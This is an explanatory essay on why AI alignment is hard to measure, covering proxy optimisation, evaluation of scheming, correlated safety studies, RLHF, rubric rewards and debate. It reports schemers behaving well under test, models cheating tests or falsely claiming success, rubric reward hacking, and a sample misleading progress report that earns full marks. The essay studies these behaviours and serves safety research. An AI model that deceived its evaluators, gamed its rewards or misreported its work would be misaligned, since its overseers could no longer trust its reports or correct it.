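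Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* makes two objections to this condition. First, the loss becomes very large only if the neglected attribute can fall very low, which may be impossible. Second, compactness rules out any measure of value that has a lower bound, but proxies can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth illustrates the first objection with a world whose value is happiness $x$ plus beauty $y$, where neither can be negative and $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y=0$. The total value falls if the world started at (3, 3) with a total of 6, but rises slightly if it started at (2, 2) with a total of 4.

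Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

- *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best possible state, some neglected attribute is above its minimum. Fully optimising the proxy then misses the best outcome, but may still improve on the present.
- *Actual Balance* requires that some neglected attribute is above its minimum now, and that any state where it reached its minimum would be worse than the present. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

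Actual Balance seems plausible for a model's honesty about unchecked work. Today's models are at least somewhat honest, and a model with no honesty at all would probably be worse than they are, however well it programmed. But the result applies only if honesty competes with the measured abilities for limited resources and optimisation continues to the end. It also doesn't show how soon the harm would begin.

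Including every attribute in a proxy doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a restaurant agent that optimises for both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues prove that when the possible states are bounded, a proxy that gives weight to every attribute can still lead to the worst state on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where increasing one attribute means reducing another.

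They also show that an agent can agree with people about most states and still cause a disaster. In their railway example, an agent chooses between four settings of the track. It values three of them as people do, the best at 0.9, but it values the fourth, which causes a crash, at 1.0. It therefore always chooses the crash. With a continuous range of states, such a disastrous proxy exists however strict the test of agreement, because the disagreement can be confined to a very narrow range around the worst state.

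This proves that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike isn't particularly natural. Estimating the risk requires knowing which value functions training tends to produce.

Another natural mistake is to reward a useful step as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can repeatedly collect a twentieth of the final reward by staying at an intermediate step. Reaching the goal brings the full reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in a state with little reward. Staying at the intermediate step gives a higher average reward, so the agent never reaches the goal.

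### When limited optimisation still helps

Most of these theorems describe optimisation taken to its limit, but a developer can stop earlier. In Neth's example, an optimiser that starts at (2, 2) could raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, because the world still has unused resources. The total would then be 6, well above the 4.25 it reaches if optimisation continues. Neth calls a proxy locally valid if increasing it improves the target near the starting point. Optimising such a proxy helps if someone stops in time.

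To stop in time, people need to be able to tell whether the target is still improving, but they may not need to measure it very precisely. The curve $d(1-0.1d)$ peaks at $d=5$, and going to 6 loses only 4% of the maximum gain, while going to 7 loses 16%. This tolerance for overshooting depends on the curve being smooth. It wouldn't help much if the target collapsed suddenly, or if the harm appeared long after the optimisation that caused it.

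Developers can also update the proxy as they go. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if they collected fresh preferences and retrained the reward model in $k$ rounds. If the constants stayed the same and the distances from each round simply added up, the RL curve would become

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The target would then peak at $k$ times the distance, with $k$ times the gain. They didn't test this, and expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. Fresh preferences also correct the reward model only where the raters are right.

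Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a more ambitious scheme in which people keep changing which attributes the proxy includes, based on how much each currently affects overall value. In their model, this eventually leads to the best state. Neth objects that people would need to measure every attribute and its effect on value, and that they usually use a proxy because they can't.

Another option is to make the optimiser less extreme. Cross and colleagues recommend quantilisers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of options rather than always taking the top one. Suppose one option in a million is a disaster that scores highest on the proxy. A maximiser that considers every option will choose it, while a quantiliser that samples from the top 1% will choose it about once in 10,000 decisions. This protection works only if dangerous options are rare, and the risk adds up over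 many decisions. A system that makes 10,000 such decisions a day would choose the disaster about once a day.

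## Why alignment may have no direct measure

It is especially hard to notice when the target stops improving if alignment means that a powerful system won't act against its developers. Alignment in this sense depends on how the system behaves when it has a real chance to cause serious harm, and if it takes that chance, its developers may find out too late to act on it.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps human researchers align the next one. Before deploying a new generation, the team produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agents aren't scheming. The estimate should be calibrated, so that about 1% of the systems the team gives a 1% chance of scheming are schemers. To check the calibration against outcomes, the team would have to deploy systems that might be scheming and see what they did.

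Researchers therefore rely on substitutes. They can run honesty tests, look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, or train a weaker model to misbehave and see whether their methods catch it. These all produce results, often as numbers. But if a method catches a small model that researchers deliberately made deceptive, someone still has to judge whether it would catch a much larger model that became deceptive in some other way. Bowkis and colleagues class this judgement as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, so they expect humans to get it systematically wrong.

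Their evidence for this is partly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing their ideas. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, has corrected its mistakes less well. These examples show that experts can be wrong for decades, but nobody has measured how often alignment researchers misjudge their own evidence.

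Even a small error rate would matter because the plan repeats the judgement for each generation. If every assessment had an independent 2% chance of letting a scheming successor through, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations would be about 18%.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to find than mistakes in human research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model under evaluation that it is being tested.

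### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

Many fields, including most of medicine, have to work without a quick and direct measure. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Charlie Griffin explains what might make alignment different. There is often a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly, but the patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

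Capability research faces this trade-off in a mild form. A company that wants its AI to do profitable work can get more direct feedback by accepting more financial and legal risk. It can raise the risk gradually, and an irresponsible company could collect several results even at the riskiest end. Fuzzy work can get feedback this way too. A document about company culture is hard to judge, but a company could look at its effect on profit. A good research idea should eventually raise benchmark scores, even if its value is hard to judge in isolation.

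Griffin argues that measuring the results of automated capability research isn't dangerous in itself, although the research could still produce a misaligned system. For alignment, by contrast, the most direct experiment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system. The safe alternatives are much less direct. One of the most obvious is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, which invites the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

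Developers still get some direct feedback on alignment. If a deployed agent with limited powers deletes a customer's files or lies about its work, they can correct it. But they don't get feedback from situations where the harm would be irreversible. Whether smaller failures are a good guide to those situations depends on why the system behaves well. A careless bookkeeper will probably make mistakes with small sums as well as large ones, but an embezzler may handle small sums honestly for years to get access to large ones. A scheming model may likewise behave well when little is at stake to gain the chance to do something more serious, and this would be easier if it could recognise when it is being tested.

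Drug researchers test on cells, then animals, then small groups of volunteers, and each stage gives them some evidence about the next. Early tests of an AI system may be less informative, because the system could behave well in order to pass them, which a drug can't do.

Griffin also points out that progress in alignment and progress in capability have no common unit, so the common question of whether alignment research can go "as fast as" capability research is badly posed. Researchers need to solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach that level. Comparing rates of improvement on any available scale therefore can't show whether alignment will be ready in time.

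### Which mistakes reality corrects

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave an older explanation of the difference. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and training on those predictions corrects the beliefs, or as he writes, "reality hits back". But if a system has a goal that leads to good behaviour in every training case and bad behaviour elsewhere, nothing in training corrects the goal, because many different goals fit the training record equally well.

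Yudkowsky adds that human approval can't reliably supply the missing correction, because a system can also earn reward by deceiving the people who give it. He also thinks many problems, such as the ability to look aligned on purpose, will appear only in very capable systems. If that ability appears about as early as the average problem, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after systems have begun to deceive their testers. This illustration is based on a guess, but it shows why solving every problem people can see today might not be enough.

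Nate Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that many kinds of training lead to the same general reasoning skills. Arithmetic, engineering and games all reward accurate beliefs and workable plans, so a system that learns from any of them gets better at forming both. But these skills are compatible with almost any goal, and there is no similar pressure towards the goals its developers prefer. He expects that a system will at some point become much more capable far outside its training, and that it will then lose habits its developers trained into it, such as letting them shut it down.

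*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 post written at the company Goodfire AI, imagines a model that has picked up a false belief and a bad desire in training. The model believes that answers to problems with logarithms almost always begin with 2. When it uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation fails, which gives the model a reason to find the mistake. The model also wants to make people psychologically dependent on it, a desire it learned because raters rewarded flattery. It may notice this desire too, but no failed simulation will show that the desire is a mistake, so whether the model tries to change depends on what else it wants.

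The same post argues that badly designed training still tends to make a model more capable. If an engineer accidentally replaces weather records with Spanish Wikipedia, the model won't learn much about weather, but it will still learn something. Even deceiving a supervisor can require a model to become cleverer. Alignment doesn't benefit from mistakes in this way, because an error in the reward doesn't usually teach another useful form of honesty.

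This asymmetry between beliefs and goals seems real, but it has exceptions. Reality corrects only the beliefs that affect something a system can observe. A model's opinion about which research question deserves a year's work may go without clear correction for a long time. Errors in a model's goals can also be corrected if it already wants to do what its developers intend, because its remaining mistakes about their wishes are then factual, and it can ask. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts that a model could have such a desire, but points out that developers first have to instil it cleanly enough to dominate the model's other desires. So the disagreement is largely about how accurately developers have to instil it.

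Soares relies heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who passed on more genes, yet humans invented contraception once they were capable enough. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. A reader of Soares's essay made the related objection that evolution resembles AI development in some ways but not others, and that any successful approach to alignment will exploit one of the differences. Developers can inspect their systems and change the training when it goes wrong, which evolution could not do. The post from Goodfire AI also uses the comparison with evolution, but its logarithm example doesn't depend on that comparison.

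Soares expects systems to do better on alignment metrics before the jump he predicts, and thinks this will create a false sense of security. If good scores are equally likely whether or not a system is dangerous, they aren't evidence that it is safe or that he is right. He admits that this is inconvenient, and says he could change his mind if we had a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed certain thresholds of capability without the jump, though he can't yet say which thresholds.

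### Revenue and chips as a check on capability

Bowkis and colleagues based their plan partly on a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about whether people can safely automate alignment research. A reader replied that capability research can always fall back on objective measures, such as revenue from AI or, later, world production of chips and electricity, while alignment research has only human judgement, which may be faulty. Carlsmith largely agreed and said that capability research may well be inherently easier to automate.

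Revenue is a poor guide for day-to-day research because it arrives late, depends on marketing and prices, and can rise when a model flatters its users. But it limits how long a company can stay wrong about whether its products are useful. It also partly reflects alignment, since a model that ignores instructions loses customers. However, it gives no warning about a system that serves its users well only while it needs to.

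The same reader pointed out that capability researchers can recover from failure and try again. This may matter more than the difference in measurement. Suppose each attempt at a project independently has an 80% chance of success. A team that can try three times has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once, even if it learns nothing from its failures, while a team whose first failure is final has an 80% chance. Both teams can tell equally well whether an attempt has succeeded, but only the first can try again after a failure.

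### Ten studies that agree

If no single observation can show that a system is safe, researchers might hope to combine many weaker ones. Bowkis and colleagues consider combining them the second major difficulty. They imagine an agent that has produced ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how such agents behave, the evidence is much weaker than it looks. They give no figures, but a numerical example is easy to construct.

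Suppose the successor is equally likely to be safe or scheming before anyone studies it. A safe system passes every study, and a scheming one passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent, each pass doubles the odds that the successor is safe. Ten passes multiply those odds by $2^{10} = 1024$, so the probability of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a probability $a$ of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, every system passes every study. After $n$ passes, the probability of scheming is

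$$P(\text{scheming} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{a + (1-a)\,2^{-n}}{1 + a + (1-a)\,2^{-n}}$$

| Number of studies, all passed | Independent studies, no shared flaw | Shared assumption with a 10% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

If the studies share an assumption, the risk never falls below about 9%, however many studies the team adds. Checking the assumption helps much more than adding studies. If further work halved the chance that the assumption is wrong to 5%, ten passes would leave a risk of about 4.8%.

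Useless studies always come out clean, so ten clean results are some evidence that the assumption is wrong. If the studies work, all ten come out clean only about half the time, because half the possible systems are schemers and nearly all of those fail at least one study. Ten clean results should therefore raise the team's estimate that the assumption is wrong from 10% to about 18%. In that case the studies are useless and the chance of a schemer is still the original 50%, so the overall risk is half of 18%, or 9%. Leaving the estimate at 10% would put the risk at only 5%.

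If a wrong assumption turned each study into an independent coin toss, the problem would almost disappear. Ten heads in a row would be so unlikely that the team could be fairly sure the assumption was right, and the risk would be about 0.1% again. The danger comes from a flaw that makes every system look safe. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would create such a flaw, so the pessimistic version of the example is the relevant one for scheming.

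Using different methods can help more than running additional studies. If five of the ten studies rest on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a risk of about 1.6% remains after all ten pass. But it is hard to know whether the two assumptions are independent. Bowkis and colleagues note that the agents that write the studies may share weights and training data, the human reviewers may have the same blind spots, and the whole field may use the same concepts. Studies that were independent can also fail together when a new ability appears. For example, if a model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

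One reader of the paper expected instead that people would know some AI-written research was bad and discount all of it, so they would learn little from it but wouldn't become overconfident. That would be safer, but whether they avoid overconfidence depends on how they discount. Suppose a cautious team treats each pass as favouring "safe" by only 1.2 to 1, but still multiplies the results as if they were independent. After ten studies it estimates a 14% risk, which is cautious enough. After 50 studies its estimate falls to about 0.01%, while the true figure in the example is still 9%. Since agents can produce many studies quickly, discounting each one doesn't replace checking what the studies have in common.

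Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, a method from safety engineering that maps which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. Such a map can include only the assumptions someone has thought of. A team could also ask an agent to choose a few key papers so that there is less to combine, but it would have to trust the agent's choice. Existing methods for helping people supervise difficult work, such as having two models debate a question, don't yet solve the problem, because they break a question into parts and most rely on the parts being easy to put back together.

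### Whether measurement is impossible in principle

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes the stronger claim that nobody could measure misalignment even in theory when the objective is sufficiently complex. Measuring how far a system's objective is from the true one would require writing down the true objective, but people use proxies because they can't do that. If they could reliably measure the gap, they could use that measure to design a better proxy.

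The argument is convincing against a *perfect* measure. Suppose a measure could give the exact distance between any behaviour, in any situation, and what people want. Minimising that distance would be the right objective, so building the measure would be at least as hard as specifying the objective. Anyone who claims to have a complete alignment score therefore has to explain how they specified the objective.

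This objection doesn't apply to a partial gauge, which doesn't have to cover every case. People can recognise a violation without a full definition. If a model claims to have run a test it never ran, nearly everyone can agree that this was dishonest, even if they disagree about white lies. If a partial gauge helps someone design a somewhat better proxy, as LaCroix expects a reliable gauge would, that is a practical benefit rather than a contradiction.

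LaCroix's conclusion seems to depend on partial measurement. He says alignment is a matter of degree and that people should ask whether a system is aligned *enough*, for whom and at what cost. Answering that requires at least a rough way of comparing systems. He also allows that evaluation may be feasible for simple, well-specified tasks. His argument therefore works better as a warning against treating one benchmark as a complete measure of alignment.

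LaCroix's argument, which is about defining alignment, applies more to some meanings of alignment than to others. People disagree deeply about what a fair allocation of police officers would be, so there is no agreed standard for measuring whether an AI system allocates them fairly. But they mostly agree that an AI system shouldn't secretly work to disempower its developers. This behaviour, called scheming, is comparatively easy to define, and the main problem is observing it. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about that problem, so answering one argument wouldn't answer the other.

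Partial measurement has severe limits when failures are rare. If a system behaves well in $n$ cases drawn at random, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such cases is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 cases without a failure, that upper bound is 0.1%. This would be excellent for spelling mistakes, but a system that takes a million actions a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day, and a single failure might be catastrophic. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the cases in deployment, and researchers can't create test cases that resemble a real opportunity to seize power.

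A partial measure of alignment stays valid longer if the developer keeps it out of training and uses it only to check the result. But if the developer keeps changing the training until the check looks good, the check has become another target.

### Three kinds of alignment research

Carlsmith's essay gives reasons to think the measurement problem covers only part of alignment research. He divides research by how people can evaluate it:

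- "Number go up" research improves a clear quantity. Capability researchers can try to predict text more accurately, and alignment researchers can try to reduce how often a model flatters users or cheats on tests.
- "Normal science" requires fuzzier judgements, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But people can make predictions from rival interpretations and test them.
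- Conceptual research has to rely on thought and argument, because neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle it in time. Examples include identifying new ways for AI to become dangerous and deciding whether a whole safety plan makes sense.

He is fairly optimistic about the first two. Humans have a good record of evaluating experimental science, and much alignment research is experimental. Companies also want AI that can do biology and physics, where work is similarly hard to evaluate, so they have a commercial reason to develop evaluation methods that alignment researchers could use. He is much less confident about conceptual research, because people in fields such as philosophy and futurism still disagree about what is good.

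One reader doubted that normal science can do without conceptual work. He had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling molecules, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both results. He thought one of the experiments wasn't measuring what the experimenters believed it was. An alignment test could have the same flaw, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal it.

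Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can check an idea, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Once someone suggests that an experiment measured the wrong thing, others can probably test the suggestion. The reader pointed out a limit to this. If an AI reviewer names an important idea that a paper is missing, a person can usually check the claim, but they can't easily check a claim that nothing is missing. This makes it much easier to measure how good a reviewer's criticisms are than what it overlooks.

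Carlsmith only partly disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues. He thinks empirical work may be enough to produce an AI that people can trust and that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. But he accepts that the case for trusting that AI would be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this same overall safety assessment. Most alignment research could therefore be measurable even if the decision that depends on it, whether to trust the AI, is not.

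### Failures that are already visible

Many of today's alignment failures happen at low stakes. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are often easy to catch, because current models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. They cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published for impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. The figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest.

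Impossible tasks make honesty easy to measure. Any claim of success must be false, so a simple program can count the false claims without anyone examining the work. Developers can then compare training methods and see whether the rate of false claims falls.

The result may not carry over to other tasks. A model could learn to recognise impossible tasks and admit failure on those, while still exaggerating on difficult tasks where nobody knows the answer. Researchers could test this by giving the model tasks that are possible but very hard, paying experts to check a sample, and seeing whether its rate of false claims on these tasks rises and falls with its rate on impossible ones.

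Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the fuzzy tasks that concern them most. Researchers could choose tasks that specialists can judge well but non-specialists can't, give the non-specialists help, and use the specialists' verdicts to see whether it worked. They could also use finished research projects whose results are too recent for the model to have seen. In both cases, someone knows the answer and can score the people or models who don't. These experiments would measure how well a method of supervision works despite a gap in knowledge. They can't establish that it would work with a much larger gap, when no human specialist could judge the answer.

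Visible failures therefore give alignment researchers feedback, at least for now. This feedback is most useful for faults that a model doesn't try to hide. It could also become less useful for detecting scheming as training improves, because removing the obvious failures leaves a cleaner record whether or not hidden failures remain.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge takes the opposite view to Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks judging outcomes is probably easier than bringing them about, so a system's grasp of what people value should carry over to new situations more reliably than its ability to act in them. One piece of evidence is that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models whose answers they score.

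If Millidge is right, the lack of a direct measure matters less, because a judge that learned from cases people understand could keep giving good verdicts in cases they don't, and developers could use those verdicts as a score. People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't have produced, just as most diners can tell a good meal from a bad one without being able to cook it.

But reward models are easy to train partly because they learn to predict what people approve of, including what people approve of by mistake. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments could hardly tell which partners had made things up, and a reward model trained on their ratings would have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues also found that smaller reward models held up less well under optimisation than larger ones. A small network may predict preferences accurately for ordinary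 answers but fail on the unusual ones that a strong optimiser finds.

Knowing what people value is also different from wanting to act on it. A con artist may understand a victim's wishes very well. For a similar reason, Soares isn't reassured by language models that do as well on moral dilemmas as on other questions. Millidge's argument gives good reason to expect that capable models will understand human values in unfamiliar situations, but less reason to expect that they will act on that understanding. Developers can't safely test how models will behave in those situations.

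*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, describes optimists as claiming that if an AI is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, that motivation can guide it in a wide variety of situations. Pessimists question whether it really has that motivation. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about autonomy and supervision, and its author ends up mostly pessimistic. An AI's judgement only has to generalise a little between checks if people regularly review its work and can correct it. It has to generalise much further if the AI acts for long periods on problems that nobody else understands, and people then have fewer opportunities to discover that it hasn't.

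## Training on preferences, written rules and rubrics

Developers already train models on fuzzy goals such as helpfulness and good medical advice. No program can directly score answers against these goals, and people can't score every answer in a training run, so a model usually has to do the scoring, either by imitating people's judgement or by applying instructions they wrote.

### Learning a score from comparisons

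The oldest of the common methods starts with people comparing answers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. A reward model gives each answer a score, and a formula turns the difference between the scores into a predicted choice.
3. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.
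4. The reward model then scores new answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The usual formula in the second step is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A score difference of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that raters will choose $A$ about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

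The score reflects the judgement of the raters and of whoever wrote their instructions. Suppose raters who can't see a model's work compare a frank report with a polished one that overstates the results, and prefer the polished one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices will score the polished report higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, however many comparisons developers collect.

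A single score also loses the reasons for a choice. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that a rater may prefer an answer because it is truer, more cautious, more polite or just shorter. The reward model mixes these reasons, so training can reward an answer that is reassuring but false. *Rethinking Verifiability* adds that reward models usually see only the answer, even if the raters had other information. It suggests giving raters and reward models the same information.

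### Written principles and a model judge

Developers can also write down what they want and have a model apply it. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, they write a list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. A model criticises and revises its own answers against the principles, then trains on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers according to a principle, and its choices train a preference model much as human choices would. Training on a model's choices in this way is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

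OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, use narrower questions. Developers break a policy into short statements that are easy to check, such as "the answer apologises" or "the answer lectures the user". A model judge estimates whether each statement is true, and a weighted sum of its estimates is added to the ordinary reward. The developers choose the weights so that the kinds of answer they consider ideal score highest.

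Deliberative alignment, also from OpenAI in 2024, teaches the rules to the model under training. A model writes answers with the safety policy in its prompt, reasoning about which parts apply. A judge that has the policy keeps the good examples. The model then trains on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so it has to learn to recall the rules itself. The judge also provides a reward in a later reinforcement learning stage.

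In all three methods, people write the rules but a model interprets them in each case. Zhou and colleagues note that principles still need interpretation, a way to settle conflicts, and revision when they fail. For example, principles that call for both honesty and avoiding needless distress may conflict when a frightened patient asks about a prognosis. The reward then depends on how the model balances them, even if the people who wrote the principles would have balanced them differently.

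### Rubrics, and a misleading report that scores full marks

A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a pitfall 0.9. A rubric score therefore depends on the judgements made in writing the reference answer, writing the criteria, setting the weights and deciding whether an answer meets each criterion.

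The same weights can score a progress report. Suppose a developer asks a model to repeat a published experiment on five datasets. It writes the code for all five, but three runs crash. It could report truthfully:

> The code for all five datasets is ready, but only two ran. The other three crashed, so I have no overall result to compare with the paper yet.

Or it could mislead without writing a false sentence:

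> I built the evaluation for all five datasets. Average accuracy was 84%, close to the published 85%. Results may vary slightly between runs.

The 84% is the average of the two datasets that ran.

| Criterion | Weight | Misleading report, judge sees only the report | Misleading report, judge also sees the log | Honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the work done | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
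| Gives the main result as a number | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Compares it with the published result | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mentions a limitation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoids presenting unfinished work as finished | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Is clear and well organised | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Share of total weight** | **4.3** | **100%** | **79%** | **67%** |

If the judge sees only the report, the misleading version gets full marks. Giving the judge the log exposes the deception, but the misleading report still beats the honest one, because the points for including a number and a comparison outweigh the penalty. To fix this, the developer could give zero to any report that fails the honesty criterion. Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that some requirements, such as privacy, should act as constraints, so that an answer can't make up for violating them by doing well elsewhere.

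### Gains outside mathematics and code

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards in medicine and science, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, their best method achieved a relative gain of up to 31% over training on a judge's direct mark from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%.

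GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers in this comparison, so some of the 31% could come from learning its tastes. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is harder to explain that way because its questions have fixed answers. A further experiment, with training prompts taken from HealthBench itself, compared several sources of reward:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
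|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points over the plain mark, and using both added 12. So part of the benefit of rubrics comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer. In the main comparison, one generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

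In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up the criteria with fixed weights. This avoids choosing weights by hand, but makes it harder to see why an answer scored well.

### Learning to please the judge

Later studies checked whether a stronger judge would agree with the rewards given in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, with either a weaker or a stronger model as the judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

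With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the rejection rate rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was passing a criterion that had two requirements when the answer met only one.

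Even a better judge can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. The panel compared the medical model trained under the stronger judge with the original. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete than the original's, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise.

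About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding something. Listing facts that an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore suspect that the rubrics encouraged long answers full of claims, though they haven't shown that this caused the decline. The panel used to check the judges consists of models too, and may share the judges' faults.

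Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide more direct evidence about causes because they added the biases to the judge themselves. In one run, they gave Qwen3-4B a bonus whenever its answer praised itself. Training with the bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without it raised the score to 47.4. The model found a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, it didn't exploit the bias.

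One possible remedy is to keep changing the rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion wouldn't always raise the score. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to check progress on separate benchmarks.

Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's medical score rose to 72% when graded by GPT-4o-mini, but its score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% after 240 steps and then declined. In science, the score from Sonnet fell 21.5 points from its peak, and dropping half the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points. Dropout barely changed the peak scores, so it mainly slowed the damage from training too long. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubrics before training, which developers could combine with dropout.

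Developers may also be able to stop training earlier without using a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the model was to write certain answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap between the two likelihoods stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score would not have helped developers decide when to stop, because it was still at or near its highest when training ended.

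### Debate as help for a weak judge

Better rubrics don't help much when the judge can't tell whether a criterion is met. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a second capable model to point out flaws. The hope is that recognising a flaw once it has been pointed out is easier than finding it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and earned more reward when the judge believed the solution less. Neither the debaters nor the judge used the answer key, so the researchers could use it to detect when the judge was being fooled.

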